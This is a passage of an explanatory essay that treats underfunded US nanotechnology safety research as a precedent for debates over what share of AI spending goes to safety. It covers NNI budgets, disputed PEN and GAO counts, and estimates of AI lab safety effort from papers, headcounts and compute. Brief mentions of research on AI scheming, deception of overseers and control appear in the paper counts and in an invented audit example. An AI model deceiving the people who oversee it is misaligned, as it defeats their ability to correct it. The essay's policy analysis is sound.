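# Underfunded nanotechnology risk research as a precedent for the AI safety funding gap

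## How nanotechnology risk research came to be called underfunded, 2000 to 2006

Nanotechnology is the design and manufacture of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, usually between 1 and 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter). A carbon nanotube, one of the field's best-known products, can be about one nanometer wide, tens of thousands of times thinner than a human hair. By 2005 manufacturers were putting nanomaterials into sunscreens, stain-resistant trousers and eyeglass coatings, and the US government was spending about $1 billion a year on research into further uses. Critics estimated that about 1% of that money paid for environmental, health and safety (EHS) research, which studies whether the materials harm people or the environment. The case is a possible precedent for artificial intelligence, where critics likewise say that too small a share of spending goes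 to AI safety research, which is intended to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.

### The initiative and its budget

The federal research came under the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which President Bill Clinton announced in 2000. Its budget grew from $464 million in fiscal 2001 to a requested $1.1 billion for fiscal 2006, according to the House Committee on Science's *Research on Environmental and Safety Impacts of Nanotechnology* (2006), the printed record of a hearing on the subject. (A US fiscal year begins in October and takes the name of the year in which it ends.)

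The NNI budget is a total calculated afterward from the agencies' reports. By late 2005, eleven agencies had nanotechnology research programs, including the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress funded each agency separately, and each spent the money on its own mission. The initiative's coordinators could set goals, but as the physicist Andrew Maynard (2006) pointed out in *Nanotechnology*, they had no authority to set an agency's research agenda or to find the money for it. Because there was no central fund to redirect, anyone who wanted the NNI to spend more on safety had to persuade the agencies one by one or appeal to Congress and the White House.

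The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which became law on December 3, 2003, gave the NNI a statutory basis and authorized $3.7 billion for five agencies over fiscal 2005 to 2008. It also set up an interagency committee and an advisory committee, and required annual reports to Congress and outside reviews. The Act required the program to integrate research on environmental concerns with the rest of its work, but did not specify an amount or share of funding for it. At about the same time, the agencies formed a working group on environmental and health implications, which had no power over budgets but let agencies that funded nanotechnology talk to those that might have to regulate it.

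### Why a smaller particle can be a different hazard

Toxicologists can learn much about the risk of an ordinary chemical from what it is and how much of it reaches the body. Maynard argued that for engineered nanomaterials, size, shape, surface chemistry and coatings can matter as well. He has used a skillet and a knife as an example. Both are mostly iron, so someone who knew only their chemistry would expect them to be equally dangerous, but the knife cuts because of its shape. Size can change a material's behavior just as much. Aluminum, which is unreactive enough for a soda can, is explosive as a nanoscale powder.

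Some of the early laboratory evidence was alarming. Carbon nanotubes caused inflammation and granulomas (small clumps of inflamed tissue) in the lungs of animals, and some nanoparticles seemed able to pass from the lungs into the blood, which larger inhaled particles do not normally do. In one experiment, rats died 30 minutes after exposure to nanosized particles, at a dose that would have been considered safe to receive daily if the material had been in its ordinary form. Nobody planned to sell those particles, and the researchers, who were not looking for a nanotechnology risk, found the danger by accident.

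Another problem was that regulators usually measure exposure by weight. If a manufacturer replaces particles 2 micrometers across with the same weight of particles 20 nanometers across, a hundred times smaller, the total surface area goes up a hundredfold and the number of particles a millionfold (100 × 100 × 100). A ton of the fine powder might then do as much damage as a hundred tons of the coarse one if harm depends on surface area, or a million tons if it depends on the number of particles. Maynard applied this to a forecast that the world would make 58,000 metric tons of engineered nanomaterials a year in the 2010s, and got the equivalent of between 5 million and 50 billion tons of conventional material. That range is too wide to be useful as an estimate of harm, because basic research had not yet established what to measure.

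A letter published in 1992 had already suggested that carbon nanotubes might be hazardous in the way asbestos fibers are. The forecast of 58,000 tons came from a 2004 report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering. The academies urged caution about deliberately releasing nanoparticles into the environment, for instance to clean up groundwater. They also asked the British government for £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years, just to develop the methods and instruments needed for proper testing.

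In mid-2006 there was still no well-documented case of illness from an engineered nanomaterial, although, as Maynard noted, nobody had set up the surveillance needed to detect one. Laboratory results conflicted. Matthew Nordan of Lux Research, a firm that advises companies on nanotechnology, told the House Committee on Science that one group had found fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules) toxic to human cells, while another had found that they protected rats' livers. Nordan also found that 0.6% of the 81,334 journal articles on toxicology published between January 2000 and May 2006 mentioned nanoparticles, compared with 12% for polymers.

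### Two ways of counting

The funding complaint began with a government estimate. Richard Denison's *A proposal to increase federal funding of nanotechnology risk research* (2005), written for the advocacy group Environmental Defense, cited an estimate by the NNI's coordination office that research on environmental and health implications had received $8.5 million in fiscal 2004, less than 1% of an NNI budget of nearly $1 billion. For fiscal 2006 the agencies were requesting $38.5 million out of $1.05 billion, or just under 4%. That would be more than a fourfold rise in two years, though some of it may have been a change in bookkeeping, because the White House budget office issued guidance on what to count for fiscal 2005.

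Denison wanted at least $100 million a year for several years. He acknowledged that there was no "magic number" and offered benchmarks instead of a calculation. Experts at a government workshop in September 2004 had called for at least a tenfold increase on the roughly $10 million then spent each year. An internal analysis at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency that studies dangers at work, had put the cost of starting work on workplace safety alone at $10 million to $20 million a year for ten years. Screening one conventional chemical for basic hazards cost about $250,000, and the full set of tests for a pesticide used on major food crops could cost up to $10 million. With many kinds of nanomaterial, each in hundreds or thousands of variants, the total cost of testing could grow quickly.

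The 1% figure that people went on to cite came from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies (PEN), a policy project that the Woodrow Wilson Center and the Pew Charitable Trusts founded in 2005. Its chief science adviser, Maynard, had worked at NIOSH and co-chaired the government's working group on nanotechnology risks. The NNI had first claimed about $100 million a year of risk research, then lowered the figure to $38.5 million under stricter criteria. It published no list of projects for either figure, so PEN compiled its own inventory from what the agencies made public and sorted the projects by relevance. "Highly relevant" projects were aimed specifically at the risks of engineered nanomaterials, such as a study of how to assess nanoparticles in workplaces. Projects with only some relevance included work on welding fumes and on the formation of tiny droplets.

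Maynard set the results beside the government's (in millions of dollars):

| Agency | NNI estimate, fiscal 2006 | PEN, all relevant research, 2005 | PEN, highly relevant research, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 24.0 | 19.0 | 2.5 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| NIOSH | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| National Institutes of Health | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Department of Defense | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
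| Four other agencies | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Total | 38.5 | 30.6 | 10.8 |

The famous 1% is the $10.8 million in the last column divided by the $1.06 billion that the agencies had requested for nanotechnology in fiscal 2006. The years do not quite match, since PEN counted calendar 2005. The government later reported $35 million for fiscal 2005, so matching the dates more closely does little to close the gap between its figure and PEN's.

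PEN's count was incomplete, because some agencies were slow to supply information. But its broad total came within $8 million of the government's, so missing projects cannot explain most of the gap between the government's $38.5 million for risk research and PEN's $10.8 million. The two sides were largely counting the same research and disagreeing about how much of it was really about risk. More than three-quarters of the gap is in a single row, the National Science Foundation's. Even the government's own count came to less than 4%, so the dispute was over how small the share was.

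In the inventory, PEN also found 24 projects on the lungs, five on the skin and none on the gut, although companies were already selling nanomaterials in food supplements. Most of the research on particular materials concerned carbon, which was in about a third of the consumer products on PEN's list. Silver, which was in almost as many products, was studied far less.

### The price of a research plan

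In July 2006 Maynard published a strategy for filling these gaps that would cost $100 million over two years. At $50 million a year, this was half the annual amount Denison had asked for, and people have often confused the two figures.

Maynard got to the sum by working up from a list of tasks. He took nine published accounts of what research was needed, from sources that included the EPA, the European Commission, the chemical industry and Environmental Defense (he had co-written two of the nine himself). From these he drew up eleven broad areas of research, ranked the topics within them by urgency over ten years, and picked out the work that had to start between 2007 and 2009. He then assigned each task to the agency best placed to lead it and estimated a minimum cost over two years:

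- NIOSH: $46 million
- National Institutes of Health: $24 million
- EPA: $20 million
- National Institute of Standards and Technology: $9 million
- work across several agencies: $7 million

Maynard's plan totals $106 million, or $53 million a year, about 5% of the $1.06 billion requested for nanotechnology in fiscal 2006. (Denison's $100 million a year would have been nearly 10%, close to the share that campaigners later demanded.) Maynard gave one figure per agency but no costs for individual tasks, so nobody could check how the total was built up. He presented the plan as one scientist's view, meant to start a discussion. NIOSH, which by the NNI's count had $3.1 million a year for this work, would have received $23 million. NSF, which had most of the existing money, would have led none of the work, because Maynard wanted agencies with a duty to protect people and the environment to be in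 charge. He also wanted a new interagency group with the authority to set priorities and see that they were funded, which the NNI lacked.

### The hearing of September 2006

Maynard made this case to the U.S. House Committee on Science on September 21, 2006. He compared federal risk research to a mansion built by twenty excellent builders with no architect. Researchers were doing good work, but nobody had decided what it should achieve as a whole.

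The committee already agreed with him. Its Republican chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, called the research "grossly under-funded" and said the government was "sauntering" when it should be hurrying. The agencies had promised a prioritized research plan for that spring, but the committee received it at about six o'clock on the evening before the hearing. The document listed research needs and left the priorities for later. The senior Democrat, Bart Gordon, called it "a very juvenile piece of work."

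Industry also wanted more spending on risk research. Nordan said the right level was $100 million to $200 million a year. He described companies that had halted nanotechnology projects because they could not judge the risks or predict the rules, and an insurer that had dropped small firms after learning that they worked with nanomaterials. BASF and DuPont had joined Environmental Defense and other campaign groups in petitioning the Senate for more money.

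The agency witnesses mostly defended how they coordinated their work. Norris Alderson of the Food and Drug Administration, who chaired the working group on risks, said the group was on track but could not say how long its work would take. Its members all had other duties. Arden Bement, the director of NSF, doubted that any person or small group was smart enough to identify all the risks and plan for them. Altaf Carim of the Department of Energy feared that too much direction from above would cause the agencies to miss things. His worry was reasonable, because the field had not yet settled whether to measure exposure by weight, surface area or number of particles. Gordon replied that the committee was asking for someone to coordinate the research, which did not require knowing everything. During questioning, none of the agency witnesses argued that the existing funding was enough, and Bement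 conceded that he was not satisfied.

After the hearing, Boehlert asked Alderson in writing why Maynard's count was so much lower than the government's. Alderson answered that the agencies had counted only projects whose "primary purpose" was to understand and address risks. He considered this a strict test, since it left out work on instruments for characterizing nanomaterials, and he doubted that the agencies had overcounted. He added that Maynard had not had full access to the agencies' data and apparently did not accept their definition.

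Bement's testimony makes that answer harder to accept. He described NSF's $25.7 million request for fiscal 2007 as money for projects on the environmental, health and safety "implications and applications" of nanomaterials, and an application, such as a cleaner manufacturing process, is not a study of risk. Since NSF accounted for most of the gap, Maynard's figure was probably closer to the true amount for research aimed directly at risk, though somewhat low. A list of projects would have largely settled the question, but Alderson wrote that only totals for each agency were available.

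## How the money was counted and what the government did, 2007 to 2026

### The ten percent proposal

Maynard returned to the House Committee on Science and Technology on October 31, 2007, and asked for at least 10% of the federal nanotechnology research budget to go to risk research. He calculated this as $145 million for fiscal 2008, up from the roughly $50 million a year he had wanted in 2006.

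The new figure still included the $50 million, which would pay for targeted research on questions that regulators and companies already needed answered. Maynard gave the example of Cheap Tubes, a firm that sold powdered carbon nanotubes to anyone with a credit card. Its safety data described the contents as graphite, the material in pencil leads, and he wondered whether it would take days or a decade before someone could tell a buyer how to open the bag safely. The other $95 million would go to exploratory research, in which scientists pursue their own ideas and may find hazards that nobody has thought to ask about.

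Maynard built up the $50 million from a list of tasks, but he got the $95 million by subtracting that $50 million from a tenth of the budget. He said nobody could put a firm figure on exploratory research, and he called 10% "a useful rule of thumb" that others had also advocated. The 10% was a judgment about what seemed reasonable, and the toxicology gives no reason to choose it over 7% or 15%.

The agencies had requested $58.6 million for fiscal 2008, about 4% of the total. Maynard objected to how the money would be divided as much as to the amount. NSF, which has no regulatory role, would get 49% of it, EPA 16% and NIOSH 8%. NSF's funding would be up $7.8 million from fiscal 2006, an increase more than one and a half times NIOSH's entire request. He argued that wealthy agencies were spending more on a hot topic while the agencies that best understood what needed doing could not afford to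 do it. A higher total would not have fixed this, so he also asked for one official with the authority to move money between agencies.

### Seven answers for one year

In early 2008 the critics finally got a list of projects. The NNI published a strategy for risk research that listed 246 of them and put their funding at $68 million for fiscal 2006. That was nearly twice the NNI's own official figure for the same year, $37.7 million. PEN graded the projects on the list. Separately, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, checked the projects behind the official figure. The year therefore has at least seven totals, shown here as shares of a federal nanotechnology budget of about $1.3 billion ($1,351 million in later official tables):

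| Who counted | What they counted | Millions of dollars | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNI strategy | All 246 listed projects | 68.0 | 5.0% |
| PEN | Its own wider inventory, top two grades | 37.8 | 2.8% |
| NNI official figure | Projects whose primary purpose was to study risk | 37.7 | 2.8% |
| GAO | Five agencies' projects, without the misfiled ones | 30.5 | 2.3% |
| PEN | The NNI's list, top two grades | 28.9 | 2.1% |
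| PEN | Its own wider inventory, top grade only | 20.4 | 1.5% |
| PEN | The NNI's list, top grade only | 12.8 | 0.9% |

The strategy's list was broad enough to include several NIH centers working on cancer treatments and the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, whose annual funding PEN put at $28.6 million. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, his testimony on a bill to renew the program, Maynard (2008) conceded that all 246 projects had some relevance to safety and that the NNI was right to list them. Research on a drug carried by nanoparticles, for instance, can also show whether the particles are toxic or build up in the body. But he called the $68 million total "highly misleading" because the NNI had published it without grading the projects or saying what each one cost.

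PEN gave its top grade, "highly relevant," to 62 projects on the list, worth $12.8 million. A large program qualified only if most of its work was explicitly about risk. The next grade, "substantially relevant," was for research that aimed at a product or basic knowledge but also bore explicitly on risk, such as an instrument that could be used to both develop a material and test its hazards. Adding these projects brought the total to $28.9 million.

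PEN's own inventory included many projects that the NNI had left out, and its top-graded projects alone totaled $20.4 million. The government had overcounted by listing a magnet laboratory and undercounted by missing more than $7 million of research directly about risk.

GAO started from 119 projects that five agencies had reported as primarily about risk. Its staff read abstracts and grant applications and discussed the doubtful cases with the agencies. They decided that 22, worth $6.5 million of the $37 million total (18%, which GAO's summary rounds to 20%), were about something else. NSF had funded 20 of the 22. Many of these used nanotechnology to detect hazards or to clean up pollution, for example by filtering water or treating contaminated soil. The other two, funded by NIOSH, were similar and included work on sensors for toxic gases in the workplace.

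GAO traced the error to a change in bookkeeping. Agencies had started many of these projects under an NNI category for environmental improvement. The NNI dropped that category in fiscal 2005, and program managers moved the projects to EHS because no other category fit better. GAO also found relevant research missing from the official total. Over four years, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had paid for 15 studies out of its operating funds, including one on whether titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. The NNI did not count these studies because the FDA had no research budget of its own.

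GAO's audit is the best evidence for fiscal 2006, since its staff could see documents that outsiders could not. Even after excluding the misfiled work, GAO counted $30.5 million, more than twice PEN's $12.8 million. Most of the difference was again at NSF. GAO accepted $14.7 million of NSF's research, while the NSF projects that PEN graded highest total only about $1.6 million. One reason is that NSF counted part of the budget of its large research centers, whereas PEN graded each program by its main subject. For example, PEN gave a center for environmental nanotechnology at Rice University only its second-highest grade.

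PEN's figure was probably too low for another reason. PEN listed no dollar amount for more than a dozen of the projects in its top grade, including all four at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which reported $2.4 million of risk research to GAO. Some of these projects may not have been running in 2006, but others probably were. On GAO's evidence, a little over 2% of the budget went to research mainly about risk, which is between the 1% that critics quoted and the 3% that the government reported. This suggests that PEN's 1% for the previous year was also too low.

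Maynard's comparison with Europe has a similar weakness. He told Congress that European governments had spent $24 million on highly relevant research in 2006, against $13 million in the United States. The European figure, $23.6 million before rounding, covered nine countries and the European Union's central research program, which accounted for $12.6 million of it. The American figure was PEN's count from the NNI's list. Both figures came from official lists, but PEN already knew of $20.4 million in American projects. Using that number reduces Europe's lead from about $11 million to about $3 million.

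The choice of counting rule changed the total more than fivefold, a problem that also affects counts of AI safety spending. The agencies still fell short of Maynard's 10% standard, because even the $68 million was only half of that.

### Bills and strategies

The House committee was by then drafting a bill to amend the 2003 Act. The draft would have made one coordinator responsible for a research plan, created a public database of projects, and required at least 10% of the NNI budget to go to EHS research. The House passed the bill 407 to 6 in June 2008, and the Senate took no action. Members introduced more bills in later Congresses, but none had become law by the end of 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). The NNI still operates under the 2003 Act, and the 10% minimum never became law.

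The law would have been hard to enforce because the minimum applied to no agency in particular, so each could have waited for the others to make up the share. Agencies could also have raised the percentage by relabeling existing� projects. If a water filter counts as risk research, an agency can move toward the target without paying for any new toxicity tests. GAO had just shown that projects were misclassified in this way even without a target.

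The agencies' planning was slow. Their working group took eleven months to cut the September 2006 list of 75 unranked research needs to 25 priorities. Maynard called the government's overall response "slow, badly conceptualized, poorly directed, uncoordinated and underfunded."

GAO's assessment was much more favorable, judging the priority-setting process reasonable and the coordination generally effective, and reporting that the officials involved were satisfied with it. GAO also warned that the kind of top-down plan critics wanted would depart from how the government had historically set research priorities, and might be hard to carry out because each agency controlled its own funds.

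GAO's own data give the critics some support, though. GAO matched the 97 projects it accepted as risk research against the working group's priorities. Of the 25 projects on nanomaterials in the environment, three dealt with the top priority, understanding how the materials affect individual organisms. Eleven dealt with the fourth of the five priorities, understanding how the materials move through the environment. The agencies had chosen these projects before the ranking existed, so they were not ignoring it. But the mismatch illustrates Maynard's concern, because scientists and agencies making separate choices had produced little of the research that the government later considered most urgent.

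In December 2008, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, concluded that the agencies' 2008 strategy lacked basic elements of a research strategy, including clear goals and a way to measure progress. The agencies published a new strategy in 2011.

### The rise and fall of the share

Funding for risk research had been growing, although no law required it. GAO reported in 2012 that it rose from $38 million in fiscal 2006 to $90 million in fiscal 2010, about 5% of the total. The annual figures below come from GAO for 2006, from the Congressional Research Service for 2007 to 2016, and from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) for the last three rows. The amounts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The 2009 row excludes one-time stimulus money.

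| Fiscal year | Budget category | Category funding | NNI total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | EHS | 37.7 | 1,351.2 | 2.8% |
| 2007 | EHS | 48.3 | 1,424.1 | 3.4% |
| 2008 | EHS | 67.9 | 1,554.4 | 4.4% |
| 2009 | EHS | 74.5 | 1,701.5 | 4.4% |
| 2010 | EHS | 90.2 | 1,912.8 | 4.7% |
| 2011 | EHS | 88.0 | 1,847.3 | 4.8% |
| 2012 | EHS | 109.9 | 1,857.3 | 5.9% |
| 2013 | EHS | 115.1 | 1,550.2 | 7.4% |
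| 2014 | EHS | 102.1 | 1,574.3 | 6.5% |
| 2015 (estimate) | EHS | 98.9 | 1,487.8 | 6.6% |
| 2016 (request) | EHS | 105.4 | 1,495.3 | 7.0% |
| 2024 | Responsible development | 53.9 | 2,248.3 | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | Responsible development | 49.1 | 2,122.4 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | Responsible development | 15.5 | 1,449.1 | 1.1% |

Reported spending barely changed between fiscal 2005 and 2006, then rose by 80% in two years while the hearings and critical reports were coming out. The timing fits the idea that the pressure worked, although the whole nanotechnology budget also grew by 15% over the same two years.

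By the government's own count, the total passed $100 million in fiscal 2012. Denison had asked for that much a year in 2005, when a dollar bought more. The share of the budget never reached the 10% critics wanted. It peaked at 7.4% in fiscal 2013, when 10% would have been $155 million.

Much of that last jump came from a drop in total nanotechnology funding. Between fiscal 2012 and 2013, EHS funding rose by only $5 million while the total fell by $307 million, mostly because the Defense Department reported $256 million less nanotechnology research. If the total had stayed the same, the EHS share would have been 6.2%. A funding share can rise because an agency cuts other research, which adds nothing to what is known about the risks.

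In 2014 the NNI also reduced its budget categories from eight to five, and the figures from fiscal 2013 onward use the new ones. Risk research that belonged to one of the NNI's special initiatives was now counted under that initiative. The sensors initiative, for example, included methods for detecting engineered nanomaterials to assess their effects on health and the environment. The later EHS figures may therefore miss some relevant work.

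By fiscal 2024, "responsible development" had replaced the EHS budget category. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Responsible Development of Nanotechnology* describes responsible development as a pillar of the program since it began, and says it has traditionally included ethical, legal and societal questions as well as EHS. The initiative's *NNI Program Component Area (PCA) Definitions* lists EHS research, social, economic, ethical and legal questions, and the integrity and reproducibility of research under the budget category. The 2026 supplement gives no separate figure for EHS. Although the new category covers more than the old one, it had less than half of what EHS alone had received in fiscal 2013.

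Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration report some safety-related research under other budget headings. But unless they have moved much of this work to those headings, federal research on nanotechnology's risks has shrunk sharply since the mid-2010s. Its share of the budget fell even faster, because the total had grown by 45% since fiscal 2013. Part of that growth comes from NASA now counting nanotechnology work in its science division that it had not reported before.

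The subject of the research has changed too. For 2025 and 2026, the National Science and Technology Council lists tiny particles that people produce unintentionally as an area of emphasis. These include fragments of plastic, fumes from 3D printers and wildfire smoke. Scientists study them with tools developed for engineered nanomaterials. NIOSH researchers adapted a method for examining carbon nanotubes to identify plastic particles in human brain, kidney and liver tissue. The earlier spending has been useful here, but the change in subject means that the $53.9 million overstates what the government spends on the materials that worried people in 2005. Some of the old questions are still open. NIH was still planning to finish its analysis of whether long-term exposure to one type of carbon nanotube causes cancer, more than thirty years after the first published warning that nanotubes might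 resemble asbestos.

The White House's request for fiscal 2026 would cut spending on responsible development by 68% from the 2025 estimate, and the NNI's total budget by 32%. Part of the difference arises because NSF and NIH, which pay for most of the research on responsible development, would both lose a large part of their nanotechnology budgets, while the Pentagon's would grow by 9%. But those two agencies would also cut responsible development more deeply than nanotechnology as a whole. NSF's nanotechnology budget would fall by about two-thirds and its spending on responsible development by about three-quarters. At NIH the cuts would be 40% and 57%.

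NIOSH would get nothing for its nanotechnology program, which was all risk research and had received $10.5 million in fiscal 2024 and an estimated $8 million in 2025. Maynard's 2006 plan would have given the institute $23 million a year. NIST would also lose its $2.6 million, leaving $8.2 million at NIH, $3.2 million at NSF, $2.8 million at EPA and $1.3 million at the Food and Drug Administration.

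These are the amounts the White House requested in May 2025, and Congress can refuse such cuts. The supplement came out in April 2026, when the fiscal year was half over, but it gives only the request, so the 1.1% is a proposal, not a record of what the agencies spent.

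## What share of AI spending goes to safety, 2023 to 2026

Private companies pay for most of the research on advanced AI, so outsiders cannot look up safety spending in an annual budget supplement as they can for nanotechnology. Researchers and journalists have instead counted mainly publications and staff, and in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a figure for its own computing power. The resulting shares range from about 3% to about 8%, but they measure different things, and none is a share of spending.

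### Papers and people

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected publications from the websites of three leading companies: 59 OpenAI blog posts going back to 2016, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 on, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 on. Finke gave the titles to a language model, which estimated how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities (making AI systems more able), or something else. Finke counted an item as safety research if the estimated probability for safety was above 50%, then fitted a curve to each company's share of safety research over time.

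OpenAI's share rose, DeepMind's rose slightly and Anthropic's fell, which surprised Finke because Anthropic is known as the safety company. The margins of error overlap or nearly overlap, though. One of Finke's readers also pointed out that the script had missed a separate site where Anthropic posts much of its alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend). The missing posts may explain much of the decline.

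Another reader pointed out that companies rarely publish the research that improves their best models, but many publish safety work. Safety's share of publications is therefore probably higher than its share of effort, and adding those posts would not fix this. DeepMind's figure is biased in the other direction, because the company publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots. Finke's method also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year's work by a large team.

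Secrecy matters less at academic conferences, where universities produce most of the papers. Another 2026 count covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979, excluding NeurIPS).

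The 8.3% is the highest of the recent estimates and probably the worst guide to spending. The largest group of safety papers is on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, and a few graduate students can do some of that work on a small model. A company's training run for a leading model costs vastly more and may never produce a conference paper. The safety papers are also spread unevenly across topics. Only 34 of the 2,328 papers were about scheming and deception by AI systems, and nine were about control, which means limiting the damage a model could do if it turned against its operators. Researchers publish much of their work on these subjects outside the conferences, so the true imbalance is probably smaller.

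In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson (2026) counted safety staff rather than spending. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column, Olson found that about 373 (3.4%) of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety. OpenAI had roughly 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

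Olson called the estimate rough, and Mentat notes that the estimate does not define a safety job. The term could cover work as different as alignment research, attacking a model to find its flaws, moderating content and writing policy. The denominator also covers the whole payroll, including salespeople and lawyers. If half of the 11,000 were researchers, the same 373 people would be 6.8% of the research staff. A headcount also leaves out how much computing power each person uses, which for some kinds of AI research costs more than the person's salary.

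### Computing power

Anthropic's figure comes closest to measuring resources. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company tracks how it divides its computing power partly because it considers this "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic described the figures as conservative because work that advanced safety and capabilities equally counted as capabilities, according to Soni (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

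The 6% figure covers one week at one company, which did its own sorting. The share could be quite different in a week when a large training run started or finished. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor such numbers. Until they do, the 6% is self-reported and unchecked, much like the NNI's official totals before GAO examined the projects behind them.

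### Grants and government budgets

Foundations and governments report their AI safety funding, but the amounts cover only a small part of the field. Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder of AI safety, announced in early 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. In 2023, the British government put £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The US Congress gave NIST up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 to set up an AI safety institute.

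Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts federal contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. The institute's $10 million was about 0.6% of that average and 0.0035% of the $285.9 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2025. Neither percentage is the total federal share spent on safety, because other agencies, including NSF, also fund some safety research.

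### Dividing by something larger

The companies' figures have the same problem. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research computing power, and the company also needs computing power to serve its customers. Its prospectus for selling shares to the public reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense and $16.286 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If all of that expense had been for research and the July share had held throughout, safety would have received $537 million in six months, or 3.3% of revenue. The computing power used for safety presumably cost well below that, since customers used much of the total, although salaries for safety staff would be an additional cost.

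Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's duty as a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of advanced AI. This legal form does not settle how much the company should spend on safety. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

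Total investment, at $285.9 billion, is the largest denominator available, and even $1 billion a year of safety research would be only 0.35% of it. It is also the least useful denominator, because it includes money for data centers and sales staff, and money that companies may not spend for years. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

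A share can also rise because the denominator shrinks, as the NNI's did in fiscal 2013. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, describes a hypothetical company whose safety share depends on what is counted. The company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 4% for other research, where most safety work would appear. Serving customers takes 19%, classifiers that watch for misuse take 4%, and most of the rest is idle. The 4% for other research is about 6% of the computing power used for research. If the misuse classifiers count as safety, the safety share of total computing power doubles to 8%.

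In Larsen and Dean's second version, the company cuts capabilities research to 19% of its computing power and raises other research to 11%, with most of the freed computing power going to customers. Other research rises to 37% of all research, six times the earlier share, although the computing power it uses less than triples. If capabilities research had stayed at 64%, the same increase would have brought the share to only 15%. Larsen and Dean want the cut in any case, because they aim to slow AI development.

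### Research that serves both purposes

Anyone counting safety research has to decide how to treat work that also makes a better product. For example, developers commonly train a model to follow instructions by having people or another model compare its answers, then rewarding the kind the raters prefer. This makes the model less likely to do something its user did not want, which is a central aim of safety research, but it is also a large part of what makes a chatbot worth paying for. Interpretability research can serve both purposes too, since engineers may also be able to use a tool that reveals deception inside a model to learn why the model makes mistakes.

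The conference count includes 457 papers on alignment training, about a fifth of its safety papers. If these counted as capabilities research instead, safety's share over the whole period would fall from 4.2% to 3.4%.

Larsen and Dean would count any work that advances capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, though they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, reach a similar rule by asking which mistakes do the most harm. They want to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, which would give companies a reason to relabel capabilities research as safety. They would therefore rather misclassify some harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities research pass as safety. They note that counting everything an AI company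 does as capabilities would be simplest, but would leave the company no room under the limit to do more safety research.

This rule makes sense for enforcing a limit, but it gives only a minimum for how much safety research a company does, because it excludes useful safety work that also has a commercial side. A company that wants to look careful has an incentive to count that work as safety, and it can. Reported shares could differ severalfold for this reason alone.

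Audits would help show how much companies spend on safety. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power goes to AI research, to safety research and to customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The audit would need to cover all of a company's computing power, because a company could otherwise do restricted work on the unaudited part. On their proposal's website, Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they use. Outsiders could then judge for themselves whether the projects were labelled correctly. Congress could not do this for nanotechnology when it had only agency totals. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies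 tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, the error could be larger than the share a company uses for safety research.

An invented example shows how far the definitions can stretch a single set of accounts. A company spends $1,000 million a year on research and reports $150 million of it as safety. An auditor sorts the projects by relevance, much as PEN did for nanotechnology:

- $40 million is highly relevant, such as tests of whether a model deceives the people overseeing it.
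- $50 million is substantially relevant, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably.
- $60 million is marginal, such as general software for running experiments that the safety team happens to share.

Suppose also that the company spends $4,000 million in total, including the cost of serving customers.

| What counts as safety | Millions of dollars | Share of research | Share of all spending |
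|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the company reports | 150 | 15% | 3.8% |
| Highly and substantially relevant | 90 | 9% | 2.3% |
| Highly relevant only | 40 | 4% | 1.0% |

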